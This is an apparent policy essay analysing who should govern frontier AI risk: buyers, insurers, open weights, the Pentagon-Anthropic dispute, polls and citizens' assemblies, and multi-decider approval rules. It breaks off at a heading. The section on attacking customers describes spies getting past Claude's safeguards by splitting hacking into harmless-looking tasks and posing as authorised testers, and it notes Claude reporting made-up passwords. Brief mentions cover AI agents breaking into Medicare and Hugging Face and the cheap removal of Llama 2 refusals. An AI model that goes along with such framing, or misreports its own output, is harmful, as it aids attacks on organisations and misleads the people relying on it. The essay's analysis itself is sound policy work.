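1. Buyers can refuse a model that they think is unsafe.
2. They know their own needs better than any official does.
3. A supplier that loses enough buyers has to improve, so many separate choices discipline the whole industry.

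The claims hold up well for ordinary quality. An accounting firm can try three models on last year's tax returns, keep the one that makes the fewest mistakes and switch again in six months. No agency could choose as well for thousands of different firms. But the firm can't easily judge whether criminals could use the same model to break into a hospital's computers, and it has little reason to find out.

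### What a buyer can't see

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. His main example was used cars. A buyer who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars won't sell for that, so the average quality falls and buyers offer even less.

Suppose a bank would pay $12 million for a model with strong safeguards against misuse and $8 million for one with weak safeguards. The first costs its developer $11 million to supply and the second costs $6 million. Half the developers are careful, but the bank can't tell which, so it offers the average value of $10 million. A careful developer would lose $1 million per sale at that price, so it leaves the market or cuts its safeguards. Soon only models with weak safeguards are on sale, although the bank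 and a careful developer would both have gained from a deal at $11.5 million.

AI buyers can measure how well a model writes code, but not whether its filters would stop a determined attacker. Customers who signed up for Astra in early September couldn't have known that an OpenAI agent had broken into Australia's Medicare portal, because OpenAI hadn't yet told the Australian government.

Akerlof discussed guarantees, brand names and licences as remedies. A guarantee helps if the damage is discovered and the seller can pay for it, while a brand name helps only if customers hear about the failures.

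Buyers respond to safety when they can see it. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose and that diners spent more at restaurants with good grades. They also reported less food poisoning, but Daniel Ho and colleagues later argued that a regional salmonella outbreak had distorted that result. A simple grade from an independent auditor might influence AI buyers too, though diners have a stronger motive to read the grade because they could get sick themselves.

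### Damage to people who bought nothing

Most of the harm from a misused model falls on people who never bought it. Suppose a model has a million customers, and a filter on hacking requests mistakenly blocks harmless requests worth $10 a year to each of them. Without the filter, criminals would do $50 million more damage a year, but only $1 million of that would fall on the model's customers. The filter costs the customers $10 million and saves them $1 million, so they would rather do without it, even though customers and everyone else together would be $40 million better off with it.

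Better information wouldn't solve this problem, because a fully informed customer would still prefer the unfiltered model and might even use an auditor's report to find one. When Fable 5 returned in July, programmers put up with extra refusals that were meant to protect other people.

There is some evidence that customers will reward a company for its principles. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store. But downloading a free app costs nothing, and many of the new users were probably reacting to surveillance and autonomous weapons, or to President Trump, rather than to the danger of cyberattacks. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face also did not put Anthropic ahead in the third quarter. Nobody has yet shown that large numbers of buyers will pay more, or accept a weaker model, to protect strangers.

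### Two companies and one launch

Competition can also hurt a company that takes more care than its customers ask for. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have each finished a model that needs three more months of safety work. Each can release its model now or wait until the work is done. The table shows their profits in billions of dollars.

| | Birch holds back | Birch releases |
|---|---|---|
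| Alder holds back | Alder 3, Birch 3 | Alder 1, Birch 4 |
| Alder releases | Alder 4, Birch 1 | Alder 2, Birch 2 |

If Birch waits, Alder earns 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If Birch releases, Alder earns 2 by releasing and 1 by waiting. Alder therefore does better by releasing whatever Birch does, and Birch can reason the same way. Both release and earn 2, although each would have earned 3 if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and critics of the AI industry call it a race to the bottom.

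Suppose that releasing early costs a company an extra amount, *c*, in lost business or legal liability. If Birch waits, Alder then earns 4 − *c* by releasing and 3 by waiting. If Birch releases, Alder earns 2 − *c* by releasing and 1 by waiting. Waiting is therefore the better choice only when *c* is greater than 1. If *c* were 0.5, both companies would still release but earn less.

Customers are unlikely to impose a cost of $1 billion for a danger they can't see and mostly won't suffer from. Courts might, but if victims could prove in only 5% of cases which model an attacker used, damages in those cases would have to average more than $20 billion. The cost also has to fall on both companies. If only Alder faced it, Alder would wait and earn 1 while Birch released and earned 4.

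The table covers only the two developers. If the models turn out to be safe, customers gain from the race because they get them three months sooner. The public may lose far more than $1 billion if the models are unsafe.

Real companies also compete more than once, which gives them a reason to cooperate. Suppose each promises to wait until the other releases early, and then to release early in every later round. The first to release early gains 1 now but loses 1 in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, its later losses add up to *d* / (1 − *d*), which is more than 1 whenever *d* is above one half. A patient company should therefore wait. It has less reason to do so if it thinks the next model will decide who wins the race, or if it can't see what its rival is running internally.

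Knowing more about a rival doesn't always help, however. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that could skip safety work to move faster. They found that the danger could rise when teams knew how far ahead or behind the others were, since a team slightly behind has the most to gain from skipping safety work.

Companies don't always behave as the table shows. Anthropic held Mythos back for months even though nobody would have penalized an early release. Either its executives valued something besides profit or they expected an early release to be expensive.

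### Will insurers charge for the risk?

Insurers could do the checking that customers can't. An insurer pays when things go wrong, so it has a reason to inspect a model and charge more for a dangerous one. If Alder and Birch each had to pay $1.2 billion more in premiums for an early release, both would wait.

Many insurers have instead tried to avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional clauses for January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time.

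Other insurers do cover AI risks. The German company Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company tests AI agents against its own standard before it insures the businesses that use them. This kind of cover suits a chatbot that gives customers wrong prices much better than it suits a model that helps to shut down a power grid. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. Even $300 million is small compared with the multibillion-dollar losses that a widely used model could contribute to.

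Insurers especially fear many losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to an AI failure. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about 100 claims a year, or $100 million, and the total will rarely be far from that. If all the businesses use the same model and it fails for everyone together, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer now has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion, which might bankrupt a company that could easily survive the independent failures.

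An insurance exclusion can still make people more careful, because a business that has lost its cover may ask its AI supplier for better evidence of safety. It does less to restrain a developer whose model could cause a catastrophe, since a company worth $50 billion loses $50 billion whether its model does $60 billion of damage or $600 billion.

### When the customer is the attacker

The argument for customer choice works only if customers want safe products, and some of them want to commit crimes. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the attackers got into a few of them.

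The attackers split each operation into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own, and told Claude it was working for a security company on authorised tests. Claude then searched networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made about four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also reported some passwords it had made up, so the attackers had to check its results.

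These estimates come only from Anthropic, which also sells Claude to defenders. Some security researchers complained that the company had published too little technical detail for others to check them. But Anthropic had little to gain from admitting that spies had fooled its safeguards, and the basic method is simple enough to be believable.

Anthropic noticed the attackers' activity in September. It spent ten days tracing the operation, banned the accounts and warned the victims. It could do this only because the attackers were using the model on its servers, and some organisations had already lost data by then.

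Claude could rely only on what the attackers said about who they were, and vetted access is meant to replace such claims with a proper check. OpenAI started a vetted-access programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals could prove their identity, companies could apply for whole teams, and researchers who needed fewer restrictions could apply separately.

Even good vetting can reject more honest applicants than attackers when attackers are rare. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are attackers. The developer's checks catch 90% of the attackers and reject 5% of the honest applicants. The developer then admits 10 attackers and turns away 495 honest people, so about 85% of the people it rejects are honest. Stricter checks that catch 98% of attackers and reject 30% of honest applicants would admit 2 attackers and turn away 2,970 honest people.

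Identity checks probably exclude some kinds of honest customers more than others. A large bank can easily prove who it is, but a freelance researcher or a small foreign hospital may struggle, even though the hospital may need more help than the bank. A spy agency can get around these checks by setting up a respectable-looking company or bribing someone who already has access. The developer therefore has to monitor what customers do after it admits them, and customers have to accept that it may see unpatched flaws in their systems.

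### Open weights

Once a model's weights are open, each user decides separately what to do with it. If a million people download a model and ten of them want to attack hospitals, the other 999,990 can't overrule them.

Supporters of open weights think this is better than letting a few companies and governments control the most useful technology in the world. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone. Researchers can study the weights, and small security firms can adapt the model to find flaws in software that large companies ignore. Nobody can switch the model off from abroad, which is a strong argument for anyone who lost Fable 5 for nineteen days because of a letter from Washington. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, though the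 models it considered were much weaker than those of 2026.

Opponents reply that attackers get the same abilities, without filters or monitoring. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the refusals from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. The largest open models need expensive hardware, which keeps out some casual criminals, but a spy agency or a well-funded gang can rent it. If Anthropic had published Claude's weights, it would probably never have seen the espionage campaign, and would have had no accounts to ban.

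The value of restricting a closed model depends partly on how soon an open model matches it. Epoch AI put the lag at about a year in late 2024. In October 2025 it estimated that the best open models were about three months behind on average. That estimate is now more than a year old, and it relies on benchmark scores, which can overstate the abilities of models trained with the benchmarks in mind. The lag may also differ between abilities.

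Vetted access would still be useful if an equally capable open model followed only three months later. Under public access, the invented model Kestrel would add $4.4 billion of harm a year, or about $1.1 billion in three months. Vetted access would prevent nearly all of that and give defenders time to repair the flaws Kestrel can find. Once attackers had the open model, it would add harm at a rate of $8.8 billion a year by the invented figures, less whatever the repairs had prevented.

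The argument for open weights is strong for models whose abilities are already widespread, since publishing another one adds little danger. It is weakest for the first model with a new and dangerous ability. A developer could let vetted defenders use such a model for some months before publishing the weights, but it would have to be confident that the model had no worse ability still undiscovered.

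### The Pentagon as a customer

In 2026 one of Anthropic's most powerful customers, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), demanded fewer limits on Anthropic's model. The department said that it should decide what its AI tools could safely do, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Anthropic thought that it should keep some say over its own model.

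*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

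Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to fight without human control, where a mistake could kill people. The surveillance limit was there because the model might be too good at the job, and Anthropic worried that AI made things possible that existing law hadn't anticipated.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave the company three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Lin pointed out that the threat to use the Act treated the company as essential to national security rather than as a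 danger to it.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In the terms of the game, OpenAI took the sale after Anthropic held back. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", but as a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

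Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two different laws.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
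| Result | Anthropic won on most claims, including free speech and fair process | The department won by two votes to one |
| Effect | The court set aside the label under this law and the wider penalties | The department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it |

Much of the split comes from the two laws' different wording. The appeals court decided that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions and "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the other law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

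The courts also emphasised different facts. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic couldn't see, change or shut down a model once the department was running it, and that the department tested each new version first. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude through training, and that these had stopped government users more than once. Both can be true, because Anthropic couldn't alter a copy already in use but could train the next version to refuse. How serious that danger was depends on how well the department's tests would have caught such a change, and Judge Lin found nothing in the department's records to explain why they would fail.

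The department had a reasonable complaint, because commanders need to know what a system will do in battle. One department official said Anthropic had suggested that the department call the company in real time if it needed an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that the California decision gave too little weight to this uncertainty when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". He is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute and filed his own brief supporting the department in the appeals court. There is also a democratic argument for the department's side, since the president, unlike Amodei, was elected.

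But these arguments show only that the department was entitled to buy from someone else. Judge Lin accepted that, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so. Anthropic's lawyer made the same point at a hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer answered that the department had needed to act quickly and feared "new red lines". That answer is hard to reconcile with an email of 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally declared the company a risk, in which a senior defence official told Amodei "we are very close here". By April, news reports indicated that the National Security Agency was using Mythos.

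Unlike an ordinary customer, the government scared away other customers' business as well as withdrawing its own. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were afraid of being associated with it, and a partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Government lawyers later told the court that military contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, but Hegseth's original announcement had banned all business with Anthropic.

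In the game, this penalizes waiting when it should penalize releasing. If a company loses 1 for waiting, Alder earns 2 by waiting and 4 by releasing when Birch waits, and 0 by waiting and 2 by releasing when Birch releases. A company would then wait only if releasing lost it more than 2 through liability or lost customers, instead of more than 1. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that a contractor would have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

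On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case against the Department of War, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

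Whichever side wins, a contract is a poor way to decide how far an army may use AI to watch citizens or choose targets. The people under surveillance or under fire don't sign it, and a supplier that insists on a limit can lose the sale to one that doesn't. If Congress wrote the same limit into law, "all lawful uses" would no longer include the forbidden use, and no supplier could win the contract by offering it.

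## The public

The case for letting the public decide starts with the people whom a misused model can harm even though they never bought it:

1. People who bear a risk should have a say in whether to accept it.
2. Everyone bears some of the risk from a frontier model.
3. So everyone should have a say in whether to accept that risk.

### Whose risk and whose say

People can reasonably claim a shared say over the rules for AI models, but not an individual veto, which would let one worried person stop any model. People put each other at small risk all the time without asking. A driver doesn't consult the pedestrians on her route, and few people think she should, because voters have already had a say, through their representatives, in the speed limit and the driving test.

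An engineered pandemic would endanger everyone, but cyberattacks endanger some people more than others. People in a town with one poorly defended hospital have more to lose than people in a city with ten good ones. Each person still gets one vote, so a majority that enjoys a cheap AI assistant can accept a danger that falls mainly on a minority.

National borders also limit the public's say. Most of the leading developers answer to American law, but Americans are only about 4% of the world's population. Australians had no vote over OpenAI, whose model broke into their Medicare portal. Their parliament couldn't have prevented the break-in by banning OpenAI's products, because the model hadn't been released.

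Sam Altman and two colleagues wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that people around the world should democratically decide the limits of AI systems, though they didn't yet know how to arrange this. A month later, an article in *Fortune* (2023) suggested a global assembly to agree on AI's boundaries, with local assemblies to work out the policies. But no developer or government would have to obey such an assembly. For now, people outside the United States who want a say over an American model have to persuade their own governments to either restrict its sale or bargain with the US government.

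### Four ways to decide

| Method | What people do | Powers it could exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Election | Choose the representatives who write laws and oversee agencies | All five, but only through the people elected |
| Ballot measure | Vote yes or no on a particular law or project | Setting the tolerable risk or a threshold; in principle, ruling on one model |
| Opinion poll | Answer questions without preparation | None directly; it can inform whoever sets the tolerable risk |
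| Assembly of randomly chosen citizens | Hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations | Setting the tolerable risk and reviewing past rulings, if a law gives its conclusions any force |

Experts have to measure how many attacks a model completes, because a vote can't establish that, but the public can vote on whether a finished product should be used. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up a nuclear power station that had already been built at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. A country could hold the same kind of vote on an AI model, but by the time it had organised one, the developer would probably have a newer model.

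### What people tell pollsters

Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll that asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI. The technology industry came first with 28%, ahead of state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). Six months later, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gave 1,007 likely voters only two choices, and they preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The two results are consistent, because 61% of the Fox News sample also chose some part of government, and the industry came first only because the question split government into three options.

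The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, recruited its sample from people who had signed up to take online surveys. Its margin of error of 4.2 points doesn't account for how these people may differ from other voters. The 62% is more believable because it matches the result from Fox News, which interviewed voters chosen at random from a national voter file.

Most Americans also want AI to develop more slowly. An AP-NORC poll in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) found that 64% think AI is developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. Few want development to stop altogether. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, most people wanted the United States to stay ahead of China and companies and government to manage AI together.

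The public wanted to slow AI down before the incidents of 2026, which weakens the objection that people merely react to the latest incident. In a 2023 survey of 1,001 voters reported in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. But the public does not pay steady attention to AI, and politicians can safely ignore an opinion that few people vote on. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

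Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked about a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, 63% chose the ban over no regulation, but 21% chose it over mandatory safety standards. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety rules, although the ban was worded identically. These answers can be consistent, because a voter who prefers standards to a ban, and a ban to no regulation, would choose the ban in one question and reject it in the other. But a campaigner who quotes only the 63% can make the country seem to want a ban that most of the same voters would reject if offered safety standards instead.

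Pollsters have also asked how much risk from AI people would tolerate. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports on a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Four in five would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half wouldn't accept even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

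If the other half would or might take that bargain, then at least about 44% of the sample wanted airline-level safety without ruling out a 1% chance of catastrophe. The chance of dying on a commercial flight is about one in 30 million. Perhaps people accept more danger in return for a large benefit, which is reasonable. Or perhaps they find it hard to tell small probabilities apart, in which case a legislature shouldn't copy their numbers into a law.

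### The elections of November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to deal with AI. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

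That figure is weak evidence of a mandate, because a voter could call several issues major factors. CBS News exit polls (2026) found that about nine in ten voters said the same of government corruption. AI ranked near the bottom when people had to pick a single issue. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites an October poll in which less than 1% of the electorate chose AI and data centres as the most important issue, and a Gallup poll that put them tenth out of eleven. Cato is a libertarian think tank and wary of AI regulation, but the polls aren't its own.

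The question also asked about AI and data centres together, so the result grouped voters angry about their electricity bills with voters who feared an engineered virus. Congress cannot tell from their answers how capable a model has to be before someone restricts it.

Elections are poorly suited to this sort of decision because one vote covers every issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, even though the Republican president strongly supports building them. Unlike the other methods, however, an election can put people in office who can pass a law and make a company obey it. Several members of the new Congress are preparing bills on frontier models.

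### Data centres on the ballot

Voters in some towns and counties decided a more specific question in ballot measures on data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures in ten states, 40 of which went in favour of new limits or requirements. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) counts 44 wins for restrictions. Both report only one win for the industry, apparently in Harwood, North Dakota.

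The margins were large. Voters in Trenton, Ohio, prohibited data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, with 80% in favour, and 87% of voters in Perry approved restrictions, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). But 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and places where people had already organised against data centres were the most likely to hold a vote, so the results can't be read as a national sample.

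The data-centre measures have even less to do with dangerous models. They limit electricity use, land use or the pace of approvals, and a 25-megawatt cap applies equally to a data centre that runs a frontier model and one that stores photos. Trenton's voters can keep a large data centre out of Trenton, but a company can still train a dangerous model in another state, and a criminal can then use it to attack Trenton's hospital.

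Most opponents of data centres don't give AI as their reason. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. But CBS News found that voters who think AI does more harm than good were more opposed to a local data centre, so the two attitudes are connected. Nobody knows how many of the votes were about AI.

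The side with far more money lost almost everywhere in the votes on these measures. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), though that ratio may be exaggerated. Elon Musk spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and candidates who favour AI.

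Campaign spending might sway voters more on capability thresholds than on data centres. People can check advertisements about a data centre against the noise of its fans and their own electricity bills, but they have no similar experience of a model's ability to find software flaws. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on a California ballot measure that let them keep treating their drivers as contractors, and it passed with almost 59% of the vote. Voters would find it at least as hard to check a measure on how many simulated attacks a model may complete.

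### Citizens who hear the evidence first

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling at Stanford in the 1980s to find out what people would think if they had time to learn about an issue. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes it, organisers survey a random sample, give participants balanced briefing materials, let them talk in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. A control group answers both surveys without the discussions. Suppose support for a limit rises from 50% to 65% among participants, but also from 50% to 58% in the control group because a cyberattack was in the news. The deliberation then accounts for only 7 of the 15 points.

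Opinions often change. In eight such polls that Texas electricity companies held in the late 1990s, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable power rose on average from 52% to 84%. The published changes on AI are smaller or less relevant. In Taiwan, participants in a project called vTaiwan rated five statements about AI governance before and after discussing them. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) compares the spread of the two sets of ratings and concludes that discussion reduced polarisation. In a forum on generative AI described in Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, the share of Turkish participants who said they had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%. Some may have tried a chatbot because of the forum, and others may have realised that something they already used was AI. Either way, they ended up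 better informed, but the figure doesn't measure how much risk they would accept.

Most deliberations on AI haven't dealt with dangerous abilities. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll in which 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on software that makes decisions about matters such as housing and health care. The control groups had 273 and 67 people. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports that a Swiss assembly of 40 randomly selected citizens produced 20 proposals in 2025, centred on privacy, transparency and human control.

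Forty people is a small group for settling a close question. If 55% of a population favours a strict limit, there is almost a one in three chance that a random group of 40 won't contain a majority for it. With 500 people, the chance falls to about 1%. The result also depends on who attends. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before a public event on AI and extinction at Harvard in March 2026, the audience put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 50.5% on average. The average among AI researchers in a 2023 survey was 16.2%. Inviting people at random reduces this problem, but those who give up several weekends to discuss AI probably still care about it more than most people do.

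Another objection is that the result isn't anyone's actual opinion. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that a deliberative poll describes the will of a hypothetical, better-informed public and offers participants a limited set of options. Whoever writes the briefing can therefore influence the result, much as a pollster can through wording. Voters who didn't attend may also reject the conclusions, which is a good reason to have a legislature or a referendum confirm them. That would add further delay to an already slow process.

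### What became of the company experiments

After its 2023 statement, OpenAI paid ten teams to experiment with public input. One team's process, described in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), gathered the views of more than 1,500 Americans in two weeks for about $10,000. Support ranged from 75% to 81% for the resulting guidelines on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars.

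Companies have continued to hold such exercises. In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft and other firms consulted 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents. Participants were more willing to let agents act alone if a person had to give final approval, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026). Participants in a forum run with Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) discussed AI glasses. These exercises are about how products should behave. When OpenAI cleared Astra for release in September 2026, the people who weighed the risk were its own staff and directors.

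### Slow citizens and secret facts

DemocracyNext, which supports citizens' assemblies, says that over 1,000 assemblies and similar processes have taken place worldwide, but concedes that they are slow, expensive and hard to scale. The two-week process shows that public input can be quick if people take part online and the question is narrow. Even two weeks would have been too long in June 2026, when officials had to decide whether to leave Fable 5 online that evening.

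Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, proposes dividing the work among citizens’ assemblies, experts and officials. An assembly would decide in advance how much risk society should bear and what officials may do in an emergency. For example, it could allow them to suspend a model for up to three days without publishing their reasons. When an incident occurred, experts would diagnose it and officials would act within the agreed limits. An assembly would later judge whether the officials had acted properly.

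Secrecy is harder to overcome. A full description of a new way to attack a power grid would help attackers, so organisers can't put it in a briefing pack. Companies and governments also withhold facts for worse reasons. Australians, for example, couldn't have an opinion about the Medicare break-in during the three months before anyone told them. Randomly chosen citizens can handle secrets in some settings. American grand juries hear evidence in private and decide whether to charge a suspect. But the prosecutor chooses most of what they hear, and they rarely refuse to bring charges. An assembly that got its secret evidence only from a developer or the NSA might be just as compliant.

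### Setting the limit without judging the model

Supporters of public control rightly argue that citizens can say how much danger they will accept even if they know little about AI, because that is a value judgement and experts have no special authority over it. Elected politicians and their agencies already make such judgements without asking the public directly. The Centre for Future Generations finds that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicine. A citizens' assembly could give politicians and agencies a better idea of what people want than a poll can.

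Letting citizens choose an acceptable level of risk works only if they would still accept that level when it is applied. A risk of one in a thousand per year adds up to a chance of about 10% over a century. Citizens might approve the first figure but reject the second, even though both describe the same danger, so an assembly should see both figures before it votes.

Experts then have to judge whether AI is within the limit, and they disagree. The forecasters Noetel cites put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 between 2% and 12%. If citizens set a limit of 5%, development could continue under the lowest estimate but not under the highest. The choice of expert would matter more than the public's choice of limit. Someone would also have to divide the 5% among all the models that companies will build before 2100.

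Citizens also cannot always choose a limit without knowing what they would get in return. The Australians who might accept a 1% chance of catastrophe to solve climate change would presumably not accept it for a slightly better chatbot. Citizens could instead limit expected harm in proportion to benefit, such as one dollar of harm for every ten dollars of benefit. The developer would then have a strong reason to exaggerate the benefit, so citizens would need someone they trusted to check its figures.

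## Dividing the decision among several deciders

A legislature that doesn't fully trust any single decider can have several judge the same model. How well this works depends on how many must agree before the model is released and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### All, most or any

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways for fallible people to approve projects. A project goes ahead in a hierarchy only if everyone approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. The hierarchy approves fewer bad projects, but also fewer good ones.

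Suppose three deciders each clear a dangerous model 20% of the time and restrict a safe one 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If all three must clear a model, a dangerous one gets through 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of the time. But a safe one gets through only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, of the time, so the group restricts 27.1% of safe models.

The table also gives total costs for the 100 models in the earlier comparison of deciders, where 10 were dangerous and each false clearance cost $20 billion.

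| Rule | Dangerous models cleared | Safe models restricted | Total cost if a false restriction loses $1 billion | Total cost if it loses $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decider alone | 20% | 10% | $49 billion | $85 billion |
| All three must clear | 0.8% | 27.1% | $26 billion | $124 billion |
| Two of three must clear | 10.4% | 2.8% | $23 billion | $33 billion |
| Any one may clear | 48.8% | 0.1% | $98 billion | $98 billion |

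A majority vote of three deciders produces fewer false clearances and fewer false restrictions than one decider alone. Requiring all three to agree before a model is cleared is better still if one false clearance is worse than about 23 false restrictions. Many people would say it is when the danger is an engineered pandemic, but not when it is a costly burst of fraud. The best rule for the same three deciders can therefore depend on the danger.

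### When everyone reads the same test

These gains depend on the deciders making their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that an auditor and a regulator accept the developer's own test, which misses a dangerous model 20% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time. All three then clear and restrict the same models. The error rates are 20% and 10% under every rule in the table, so the two extra deciders delay the decision without making it more accurate.

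Partial dependence is almost as harmful. Suppose the developer's test misleads all three deciders about 10% of dangerous models, and each decider's separate mistakes raise its total error rate to 20%. If all three must agree to clear a model, they clear 10.1% of dangerous models, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. Giving one decider its own test could therefore help more than adding a fourth decider who relies on the developer's test.

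### The Boeing 737 MAX

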